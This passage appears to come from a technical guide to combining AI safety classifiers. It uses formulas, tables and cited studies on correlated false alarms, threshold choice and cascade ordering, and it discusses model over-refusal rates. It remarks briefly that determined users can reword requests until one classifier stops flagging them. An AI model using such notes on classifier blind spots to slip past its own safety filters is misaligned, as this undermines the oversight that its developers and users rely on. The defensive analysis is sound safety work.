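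About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry or numerical methods, and Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had been corrected after an earlier experiment. For example, several programs checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one tested for zero degrees but forgot 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

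However, programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results because computers round numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed on the same test only eight times. Similarly, a weakness shared by classifiers reduces the gain in precision only to the extent that it causes false alarms on the same requests.

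The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They did not conclude that combining programs is useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the average system of three programs under a majority vote was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some of these three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination.

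*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the question with AI-written programs, explains that programmers tend to misread a task in the same way if they share a training background, a programming language or reference materials. Classifiers trained on the same examples have a similar problem. If the training data lacks harmless toxicology questions, every classifier trained on it may learn to treat the name of a nerve agent as a sign of harm.

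### When every classifier flags the same harmless requests

If θ is below 1 for every harmless request, each added classifier removes some of the remaining false alarms. But some harmless requests may have a θ of exactly 1 because they contain something that sets off every classifier the builder could add. Requiring more classifiers to agree doesn't remove those false alarms.

Suppose 1 harmless request in 10,000 is of this kind. In the running example, that makes about 1,000 false alarms. There are 1,000 harmful requests, so precision cannot exceed about 50% even if the system catches every harmful request. In the following table, each classifier still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, and all other errors are independent.

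| Classifiers that must all flag | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 90.25% | 1,008 | 47.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 1,000 | 46.2% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 1,000 | 43.6% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 1,000 | 37.5% |

The second classifier removes nearly all of the false alarms that can be removed. The third removes eight more but misses another 45 harmful requests, so precision falls. Each classifier after that misses more harmful requests and removes essentially no false alarms.

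If a share *s* of harmless requests sets off every classifier and each of the others sets off any given classifier with probability *a*, the joint false-alarm rate for *k* classifiers is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*^*k*.

As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only *s*. To reach 90% precision with two classifiers in the running example, there can be only about 100 false alarms, so *s* must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Showing that *s* is this low matters more than adding a third or fourth classifier.

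Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same formula for cases where every language model in a group answers a question wrongly. Chen also points out that no vote or cascade that picks one of their answers can then be right. The same limit applies to a filter that uses only the classifiers' yes/no verdicts. If they all flag a harmless request, the majority rule and the any-flag rule will flag it too.

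Gunn and colleagues model a similar shared fault, a biased police line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only 1 in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide weaker evidence than three. Independent witnesses with imperfect memories should sometimes disagree, so a long run of identical answers suggests a cause other than the suspect's guilt.

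A contributor to Columbia University's statistics blog found the mathematics interesting but criticised Gunn and colleagues for applying this result to real line-ups, noting that the paper contained no data on them and appeared to rely heavily on an assumption of independence. The criticism is fair, because the model assumes that a line-up is either unbiased or highly biased for every witness, and that a biased one gives no information about guilt. The table above needs the same caution, because its figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption and the figure for real filters may be higher or lower.

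Gunn and colleagues also considered a milder fault, which makes a test much less accurate but leaves it somewhat informative. Unanimous evidence then lowers confidence at first but eventually raises it again. A filter could need too many classifiers for this recovery to be useful. Suppose each classifier has a 90% chance of flagging any suspicious-looking harmless request and a 95% chance of flagging any harmful one. Once the suspicious-looking harmless requests make up nearly all the remaining false alarms, adding another classifier multiplies the odds that a flagged request is harmful by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Doubling the odds would take 13 more classifiers, and the system would then miss about half of the harmful requests it had still been catching.

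### Why pairwise correlations are not enough for three or more classifiers

For two classifiers, the individual false-alarm rates and phi determine exactly how often both flag the same harmless request. With three or more, the individual rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all the classifiers do so.

A small example proves this. Each three-digit pattern below shows the verdicts of three classifiers, with 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. In the first case, the patterns 111, 100, 010 and 001 each occur on a quarter of harmless requests. In the second case, the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110 each occur on a quarter of them. These false-alarm rates are far too high for a real filter, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

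| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Each classifier flags | 50% | 50% |
| Any given pair both flag | 25% | 25% |
| Phi for every pair | 0 | 0 |
| All three flag | 25% | 0% |

Every pair of classifiers looks independent in both cases. If all three were jointly independent, they would unanimously flag 12.5% of harmless requests. The true figure is 25% in the first case and zero in the second.

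The same thing can happen at realistic false-alarm rates. In the running example, each pair of classifiers shares about 1,000 false alarms if 1 harmless request in 10,000 sets off every classifier. Each pair shares about the same number if 1% of harmless requests have an independent 10% chance of setting off each classifier. Phi is about 0.1 in both cases. Requiring a third classifier to agree leaves about 1,000 false alarms in the first case and about 100 in the second. With a joint recall of 85.7%, precision would be 46% in the first case and 90% in the second. A builder who had measured only pairs of classifiers could not tell which precision to expect.

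Chen tested how well pairwise correlations predict joint errors, using 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. To predict this figure, Chen used a standard statistical model in which each language model has a hidden score for every question and answers wrongly when the score falls below a cut-off. A single common factor, which can be thought of as the question's difficulty, makes the scores rise and fall together. The statistical model predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of questions when it was fitted to the average pairwise correlation. A version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%.

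The measured rate is based on only 17 such questions, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Both predictions fall below it. Chen estimates that joint failures were about 2.5 times as common as the simpler model predicted (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

The prediction depends heavily on using the right kind of correlation. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, while the average phi between the models' right and wrong answers was 0.53. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis used phi in place of the hidden-score correlation. This produced a prediction of only 0.16% and made joint failures look 32 times as common as expected. Phi is the correct number for the two-classifier formula, but not for a model of hidden scores.

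Other tests gave mixed results. All 18 models that Chen tested on 63 difficult programming problems failed on the same five, about three times the predicted number. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen gave models 79 of these questions without the answer options, there were ten that every model got wrong. When a question has only a few possible answers, at least one model in a large group is likely to pick the right one by luck. A classifier also chooses between a few answers, but a filter usually has two or three classifiers, not 52, so it is much less likely that one of them will be right by luck.

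The gap between prediction and measurement also grew with the number of models. On the mathematics problems, it rose steadily from zero for pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67 models. A filter with three classifiers may therefore come close to what its pairwise correlations predict. But the running example shows that it can also have ten times as many joint false alarms as another filter with the same pairwise correlations, so the builder needs to count the harmless requests that all three classifiers flag.

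## Choose classifiers that raise false alarms on different requests

A second classifier removes a false alarm only if it does not flag the harmless request that the first one flagged. The builder therefore needs classifiers that make mistakes for different reasons. Coming from different companies is poor evidence of this, because the classifiers may have learned from the same public dataset or may react to the same alarming words.

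### Why classifiers flag the same harmless requests

The most familiar cause is alarming vocabulary. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a computer program, but a classifier may flag the request because of the word "kill". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses this example to explain XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models mistake harmless prompts for dangerous ones. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that XSTest's creators traced many false refusals to models that respond to particular words regardless of context. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic.

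Models learn this behaviour from their training data. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) points out that datasets for training defences often pair certain keywords with the label "attack". A classifier can then use a keyword as a shortcut, and so flag harmless text that contains it and miss attacks that don't. Two classifiers trained on such data can easily learn the same shortcut.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, raised more false alarms when harmless prompts contained more words typical of attempts to hijack an AI system. The Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7%. Each group had only 113 prompts, so the counts are small. But if several guards become more likely to flag the same harmless prompts,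 they will share more false alarms than the product rule predicts.

Another guard, ShieldGemma, flagged none of these prompts, so requiring it to agree with Granite would have prevented any false alarms on them. But *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, found that ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content in other tests. A guard that rarely errs on one kind of harmless request can err often on another, so the builder has to test candidates on the kinds that appear in the product's own traffic.

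A user's explanation does not always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a legal setting. It also cites cybersecurity research in which models refused more often when users said they were authorised. A toxicology student who explains the purpose of a question might therefore set off more classifiers than one who doesn't.

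Classifiers built from the same written policy inherit its mistakes. Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from a constitution, a document describing what they should block and allow. If such a document put every question about nerve agents in the forbidden category, every classifier built from it would tend to flag a toxicology student's question about them. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives overly broad hazard categories as one reason automated judges get XSTest prompts wrong, and uses the line between public and private information as an example. A builder who finds such an error should rewrite the policy, because another classifier built from the same document would probably repeat the error.

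Guard models that look unrelated can share errors because they learned from the same labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) was trained on the public data behind another guard model, WildGuard, with the human safety labels unchanged. If annotators had wrongly marked a harmless chemistry question as unsafe, both models could learn the mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a shared error that leads to missed harm rather than false alarms. Guards trained on the same public data had learned a misleading cue that guards trained on other data mostly lacked.

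A teacher model, whose outputs are used as labels to train another model, can spread errors in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on the probabilities that another classifier assigned to each exchange. If the first classifier scored a harmless request as 80% likely to be harmful, the second would learn to give similar requests high scores too. Classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model may also share errors without a common teacher, because they start with the same associations between words and danger.

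Finally, classifiers may receive the same incomplete or faulty input. If two classifiers receive only the latest message in a conversation, both may flag a line of dialogue because they lack the user's earlier message explaining that it is for a novel. If both receive the same machine translation, one mistranslated word can cause both to raise a false alarm.

Some subjects cause far more false alarms than others. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measured how often language models refused harmless borderline questions. On average, they refused 16.3% of questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% about illegal activities and 2.5% about unethical behaviour. If the four subjects are equally common and two models refuse independently within each one at these average rates, the formula based on θ gives a phi of about 0.05 and 47% more joint refusals than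 the product rule. These are minimum estimates, because requests within a subject also differ in difficulty, which would raise both numbers.

Some apparent false alarms are labelling mistakes. *DDOR* (2026) found a request for help making illicit funds look legitimate in a difficult subset of OR-Bench that should contain only harmless prompts. Such mistakes can badly distort a comparison of classifiers. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 requests labelled harmless in a test set are in fact harmful. Two classifiers from the running example with independent errors would both flag about 90 of those 100 but would share only about 0.1 genuine false alarms, so nearly all the overlap would come from wrong labels.

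The difficult subset of OR-Bench is still useful because models now refuse few of the prompts in most older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on several benchmarks of harmless prompts in August 2026. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15% to 45% of prompts in the newer FalseReject set. On the difficult OR-Bench subset, a separate classifier run by the provider blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5. Some of those blocks may have been correct, so a builder should read the prompts that several candidate classifiers flag before counting them as shared false alarms.

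### How much language models' errors overlap

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from language models that answer questions or grade text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

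Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same architecture. On the second set of questions, each of these links added about seven percentage points to the rate of agreement. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. This makes it harder to find classifiers that are accurate and make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

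These percentages do not apply directly to a filter, where two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The important quantity is how often both are wrong at once, which the percentages do not measure. A third test in the same study is closer to the filter case, because 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions and their ratings were compared with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65. This may partly come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by the person would look like an error by every model.

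*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average phi between two models' errors was 0.39.

Kohli converts this correlation into a number of effective votes. If *k* votes have the same variance *V* and an average correlation phi, the variance of their average is *V*(1 + (*k* − 1) × phi)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *V*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

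effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × phi).

Kohli's panel of nine models, with an average correlation of 0.391, provides 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would provide only about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, while its best single member was right on 71.8%.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If nine models of the same accuracy had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. On 51 items, every model was wrong, but on some of these they chose different wrong answers. With only two possible answers, the models would have agreed on all 51, and their unanimous answers would have been right only 85% of the time.

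When all classifiers must agree, the joint false-alarm rate is how often they all err on the same harmless request. The number of effective votes cannot replace this rate, because it describes the variance of an average. Two classifiers from the running example with a phi of 0.1 amount to 1.82 effective votes. Raising the false-alarm rate of 0.001 to the power 1.82 gives about 35 joint false alarms, but the correct number is about 1,009. The problem is worse with three or more classifiers, because effective votes use only pairwise correlations.

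Kohli's task was also language inference, not harm detection. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items, compared with 0.1% of harmless requests in the running example, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so a real filter's phi could be higher or lower than 0.39. More worrying for a builder, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, at 0.60. Picking the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

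*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes the experiment that most closely matches a filter. The researchers gave 15 openly available models the same true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim, which corresponds to two classifiers flagging the same harmless request. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. That share went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgments and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

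Those models made many individual errors, so chance produced about half of their joint errors. In a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly all joint false alarms come from correlation, so the same drop in correlation would remove a larger share of them. In the running example, lowering phi from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint false alarms from about 3,600 to 2,600. Precision would rise from 20% to 26%, so most flagged requests would still be false alarms. Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairs jointly accepted from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, depending on the pair. Which pair is chosen therefore matters far more than whether its members come from different families.

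### Combining an activation probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested a pair of classifiers that work in different ways. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects, the numbers that model computes while processing text. The other was an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the conversation. Both learned from the same kind of data.

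The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and measured how similar the rankings were. The probe's ranking differed more from an external classifier's ranking than two external classifiers' rankings differed from each other. The probe apparently detected something the external classifiers missed.

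Cunningham and colleagues then combined the scores of each pair and set every combination to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Pairing the probe with either of the cheaper external classifiers worked better than pairing two external classifiers, and pairing it with the more capable of the two worked best. They chose the weights using the same exchanges they reported results on, which could make a combination look better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe pair, so this probably made little difference.

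The low correlation is weaker support for the all-must-agree rule than for score averaging. The exchanges were jailbreak attempts, so the correlation mainly describes which harmful exchanges each classifier misses. Averaging benefits when these misses differ, because a very high score from one classifier can make up for a low score from the other, but under the all-must-agree rule different misses lower joint recall. To show that the pair also raises precision under that rule, the builder would need to know how often both classifiers flag the same harmless request. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the external classifiers did, and shared false alarms seem most likely on such requests.

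Pairing two probes may still leave their errors correlated. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on two models with those models' written answers. The probes jointly accepted fewer false claims (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because each probe was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a different kind of classifier, not with another probe.

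*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around one language model, including two probes and a guard model. No pair had failures on harmful behaviour that were clearly more diverse than those of two repeat runs with no safeguard. One possible reason is that all seven work around the same model, so an input that makes the model behave unusually may disrupt several of them. One probe also separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless text. A probe like that could raise false alarms because of a request's style, and the builder would notice only by testing it on several kinds of harmless text.

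### Ways to make false alarms differ

A builder can give each classifier different text to read. If one reads only the request and another reads the whole exchange, the second may not flag an alarming question that was answered with ordinary safety advice. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated groups of three AI reviewers who must all approve an action, with a fault planted in one source of evidence. When all three relied on the faulty source, they approved unsafe actions in 74% of cases if they were copies of one model and 73% if they were different models. When each had a separate source, the figure was 0.1% for both kinds of group.

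He and Yu programmed these outcomes into the simulation, so it illustrates the arithmetic but does not measure real models. Each reviewer accepted the faulty evidence about nine times in ten, so all three would accept it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). The advantage of separate sources depends on the assumption that only one source is faulty at a time. Even so, a builder can check real classifiers for shared sources by tracing each one's input back to its origin. Two classifiers that rely on the same conversation summary share a source of error, even if different companies made them.

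*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search computer logs for signs of an intrusion. The models' false alarms hardly overlapped, and neither did those from two representations of the same logs, but the overlap between models cannot have been small on every task. When the models judged whole blocks of log entries, one Gemini model flagged 115 of 145 harmless blocks and another flagged 116, so both must have flagged at least 86 of the same blocks. The low overlap elsewhere is the best evidence here that using different models and inputs can help, though security logs are very different from user requests.

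Developers can also train classifiers to detect different things, such as a dangerous topic and an intent to cause harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast first classifier that detects only whether content is related to biology. A topic check adds more precision when fewer of the intent classifier's false alarms are on the dangerous topic. Suppose 2% of harmless requests in the running example are about that topic, and the topic classifier flags all of these, every harmful request and nothing else. If the intent classifier's 9,999 false alarms were spread evenly across harmless requests, the topic check would leave only 200 of them, for a precision of 83%. If 90% of them were on the dangerous topic, it would leave about 9,000, for a precision of 9.5%. The second case is more plausible for a classifier that reacts to chemical names.

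A topic classifier doesn't help with the toxicology student's question, because that question is about a nerve agent. The builder needs a classifier that distinguishes questions about how a poison affects the body from requests for help making it. Separating harmful intent from harmful content, as Berlin and Swanda do in their labels, might also help if the filter should act only when both are present. But the filter would then pass harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful content that the user did not ask for, so the builder must first decide whether those cases matter.

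Different training data can prevent classifiers from learning the same shortcuts. The builder should compare the datasets and teacher models, since two guard models with different names may both have been trained on WildGuard's data. Adding harmless requests with dangerous vocabulary to one classifier's training set can also teach it to pass similar requests that the others flag. The classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so a guard can pass most prompts of this kind. That rate is 48 times the false-alarm rate in the running example, but XSTest is deliberately difficult.

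Different labellers may disagree about what counts as harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared the judgments of a demographically diverse group with those of trained policy raters and automatic classifiers on pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Policy raters marked 24% of the pairs as unsafe, while two classifiers flagged 25% and 34%. All the classifiers missed many images that the diverse group considered biased. This suggests that a broader group of labellers can reveal missed harm, but it does not show that classifiers trained on their labels would share fewer false alarms. When all classifiers must agree, a classifier trained on one group's labels can also prevent the filter from ever flagging something that only another group considers harmful.

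A human reviewer is probably the strongest choice when people have time to review the flags. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same tasks. The human estimate comes from labels drawn at random from a large crowd. A company's own reviewers may share more mistakes because they use the same handbook and training. They may also repeat the classifier's error if they see only its verdict or a summary written by a similar model, so they should read the original conversation.

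In the running example, reviewers would have to read 10,949 flagged requests for every 10 million with one classifier, but only about 1,900 with two classifiers and a phi of 0.1. A second classifier can therefore be worthwhile even if it leaves too many false alarms for automatic action.

Two classifiers can disagree often and still make a poor pair. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed only 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content. These models often disagree, but if their errors were independent, requiring both to flag would reduce OLMo's false-alarm rate only from 10% to 8.5%, and recall would fall from 46% to 42%. They differ mostly in how readily they flag anything, so Llama adds little information about which of OLMo's flags are wrong.

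### Predicting shared errors without labelled requests

Labelled harmless requests that set off classifiers are scarce, so it would help to narrow down the candidate classifiers before collecting such requests. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from ordinary writing. They gave 38 language models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together. If a compression program can store two texts in much less space together than apart, the texts have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou corrected for length and for how often each character appears by repeating the measurement on scrambled versions of the responses.

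Pairs of models with less similar patterns were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors was −0.22, after controlling for accuracy and how similar the responses were in meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared errors. Tieman and Markou used the measure to select groups of five models. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models.

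This advantage disappeared when four of the five models had to agree. The selected groups agreed less often, but when they did, they were right no more often than the other groups. The extra disagreement had removed right and wrong answers in about equal proportion. Similarly, if a filter needs unanimous flags, using more diverse classifiers could remove true detections in the same proportion as false alarms. The measure may still help a builder decide which candidates to test first, although Tieman and Markou tested it on models that answer questions, not on safety classifiers. The builder would still need to count joint false alarms and joint detections for each candidate pair.

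### How health authorities choose HIV tests that must agree

HIV diagnosis is a medical example of this kind of selection. It relies on several tests in sequence because a wrong diagnosis is serious and, in many places, most people tested are uninfected. Blood from an uninfected person can test positive on more than one test, which the World Health Organization (WHO) calls shared false reactivity. WHO (2015) tells countries to confirm that the tests they combine share as few false positives as possible.

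The same guidance distinguishes a testing strategy, which gives only the general sequence of tests, from a testing algorithm, which names the specific products. Similarly, "two classifiers must agree" is only a strategy, and its precision is unknown until the builder names the classifiers and tests them together. WHO (2019) also sets a precision target for the combined tests, which is that at least 99% of positive diagnoses should be correct.

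*Designing HIV Testing Algorithms* used data from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa to check how achievable this is. Under WHO's criteria, each test must detect at least 99% of infections. The first may react to no more than 2% of uninfected people, and later ones to no more than 1%. If two tests just met these standards and erred independently, together they would have a precision of 99.6% in a population where 5% of people are infected. Even if each reacted to 4% of uninfected people, precision would be 97%.

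The simulated combinations of tests for places where HIV is common had precision between 75.8% and 100%. The individual tests varied in quality, so shared false reactions do not explain the whole range. But *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms* names shared false reactions and poor individual tests as the two main reasons why acceptable combinations were often scarce. Five of the six sites had at least one combination that reached 99% precision under the strategy meant for them. Pairing the same test with a different one could therefore determine whether a site met the target.

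WHO now recommends that countries check locally whether HIV tests give false positives on the same samples before adopting a combination, and its *Toolkit to optimize HIV testing algorithms* includes a standard protocol for this. A builder could similarly run every candidate classifier on the same harmless requests from the product's own traffic, list each classifier's false alarms and reject pairs whose lists overlap too much. Classifiers would need this check more often than HIV tests do, because a new product feature or a news event can change the mix of harmless requests within days. People who want harmful help can also rewrite a request until one of the classifiers fails to flag it.

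## Set the thresholds and the order of the checks

After choosing the classifiers, the builder has to set the score at which each one flags a request and the order in which they run. These thresholds determine what the system flags. In most designs, the order affects only how much computing the system uses and how long users wait.

### A cascade gives the same verdicts at lower cost

A cascade of fixed classifiers flags the same requests as the all-must-agree rule, but each later classifier processes only the requests that every earlier one flagged. In the running example, the second classifier would process 10,949 requests instead of 10 million.

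Suppose classifier A costs *c*ᴬ per request and flags a share *p*ᴬ of all traffic, and classifier B costs *c*ᴮ and flags a share *p*ᴮ. Running A first costs, on average,

*c*ᴬ + *p*ᴬ × *c*ᴮ

per request. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that A should go first if *c*ᴬ/(1 − *p*ᴬ) is smaller than *c*ᴮ/(1 − *p*ᴮ), which is each classifier's cost per request that it clears. If A costs a third as much as B and flags 10% of traffic, while B flags 0.1%, running A first costs 43% as much as running B on everything. But if A costs 95% as much as B, then B should go first even though it is more expensive, because it clears nearly all requests without any help.

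The order also affects delay. If A takes 50 milliseconds and B takes 500, running A first means 90% of requests wait 50 milliseconds and the rest wait 550. Running both at once would shorten the longer wait only to 500 milliseconds, and B would have to process all the traffic.

Changing the order of the classifiers keeps the verdicts the same only if each one receives the same input in either position. If the second classifier sees the first one's score or explanation, it may repeat the first one's mistake. A cascade can also miss harmful content when the user sees the reply as the model writes it. Suppose the first classifier flags a reply after two paragraphs, the second reads those paragraphs and clears them, and the harmful part comes in the fifth. Two classifiers that both read the whole reply would have flagged it, but the cascade will miss it unless the first classifier keeps running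 and can call the second again.

### Why stand-alone thresholds waste recall

Two finished classifiers usually need new thresholds when they are combined. A threshold that suits a classifier working alone is usually too strict for one that needs a second classifier's agreement, because the second will remove many of the first one's false alarms.

The amount wasted depends on how fast false alarms increase as the builder lowers a threshold to make the classifier flag more requests. A common simplification is to treat a classifier's scores as two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones. For the classifier in the running example, the centers of the curves are then about 4.7 standard deviations apart. Lowering its threshold to raise recall from 95% to 97.5% increases its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.28%, and lowering it further to reach 99.8% recall increases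 the rate to 3.2%. The following table applies these figures to two such classifiers with independent errors.

| Thresholds | Joint recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone at 95% recall | 95% | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Two, each left at 95% recall | 90.25% | 10 | 98.9% |
| Two, each loosened to 97.5% | 95.1% | 76 | 92.6% |
| Two, each loosened to 99.8% | 99.6% | about 10,000 | 9.0% |

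Leaving the thresholds alone misses 48 more harmful requests than the third row and removes only 66 false alarms. That may be a good trade if a flag leads to a ban, but probably not if it only blocks a reply. The last row has about as many false alarms as one classifier alone, but it misses 4 harmful requests instead of 50. A second classifier can therefore improve recall instead of precision, even though requiring agreement is known for lowering recall.

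In *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics*, Tao and Veldhuis describe how to choose thresholds together for identity checks, where accepting an impostor corresponds to a false alarm. For each classifier, they list the recall and false-alarm rate at each possible threshold. They then combine every entry in one list with every entry in the other, multiplying recall by recall and false-alarm rate by false-alarm rate, and keep the combination with the highest joint recall at the desired joint false-alarm rate.

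One of their examples uses two simulated classifiers. The bell curves for harmful and harmless cases are 3 standard deviations apart in one and 4 in the other. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the better classifier alone has a recall of 82%. If both keep the thresholds that give each a 0.1% rate alone, joint recall is only 38%. Choosing the thresholds together for a joint rate of 0.1% gives a recall of 91%, with the better classifier flagging about 0.8% of harmless cases. The weaker one helps only because its threshold is loose enough to flag about 13% of them.

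When two classifiers' thresholds are chosen jointly, the pair can't do worse than the better classifier alone on the data used to choose them, because one classifier can be loosened until it flags everything and no longer affects the result. Tao and Veldhuis note that their method does this with a classifier that doesn't help. Combining tests at fixed thresholds can increase errors, as in Daugman's case, where a strong identity test made fewer total errors alone than with a weaker one.

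This guarantee holds even when errors are correlated, provided the builder counts joint detections and joint false alarms directly for every pair of thresholds. Multiplying the individual rates is simpler, and Tao and Veldhuis report that it usually gave thresholds close to the best ones even when scores were dependent. It sometimes did better than searching the joint scores directly, because a direct search can fit chance patterns in one dataset. However, their experiments used face and speech scores with the any-flag rule. For a filter that requires agreement and looks for rare harm, multiplying the rates can give very inaccurate results, as the next example shows.

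### Divide the permitted misses between the stages

A harmful request that the first stage passes never reaches the later ones, so the builder should start from the number of misses the whole system can afford. For two stages, the procedure is:

1. Fix the minimum joint recall. At 95%, the system may miss 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example.
2. Divide the misses between the stages, for instance 10 for the first and 40 for the last. The stages then need recalls of 99% and 96%.
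3. Loosen the cheap first stage until it reaches 99% recall, and accept the extra traffic it sends on.
4. Tighten the last stage until precision reaches its target or the stage has used its 40 misses.

Joint recall is then between 95% and 96%, however the misses overlap. If the misses are independent, it is 99% × 96%, or 95.04%. If the builder measures the last stage's recall only on harmful requests that the first stage flagged, multiplying the two recalls gives the exact joint recall without assuming independence.

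Suppose the first stage is a classifier that uses little compute and flags 10% of harmless requests at 99% recall, and the last stage is the classifier from the running example. If the scores follow bell curves and the stages miss harmful requests independently, each split below gives a joint recall of about 95%. The last two columns show the false alarms, first if the stages' false alarms are independent, and then if the first stage flags every harmless request that the last one would.

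| First-stage recall | Last-stage recall | Traffic sent on | False alarms, independent | False alarms, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 10% | 1,420 | 14,200 |
| 98% | 97% | 6% | 1,300 | 21,600 |
| 97.5% | 97.5% | 5% | 1,370 | 27,600 |
| 96% | 99% | 3.2% | 2,530 | 80,000 |

With independent false alarms, the 98/97 split is slightly better than 99/96 and passes on less traffic. With complete overlap, it produces about 50% more false alarms than 99/96. A first stage that uses little compute probably flags most requests that look dangerous, including most of those the last stage would wrongly flag, so real systems may well be closer to complete overlap. The 99/96 split is the safer choice because it is only slightly worse if the false alarms are independent and avoids many of them if they overlap.

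With complete overlap, the last stage alone at 95% recall would raise only 9,999 false alarms. Adding the first stage then makes the filter less precise, because the last stage has to be looser to make up for the first one's misses. A builder who multiplied the individual rates and chose 98/97 would get more than twice as many false alarms as with the last stage alone. The cascade would still save computing, which may be reason enough to use it.

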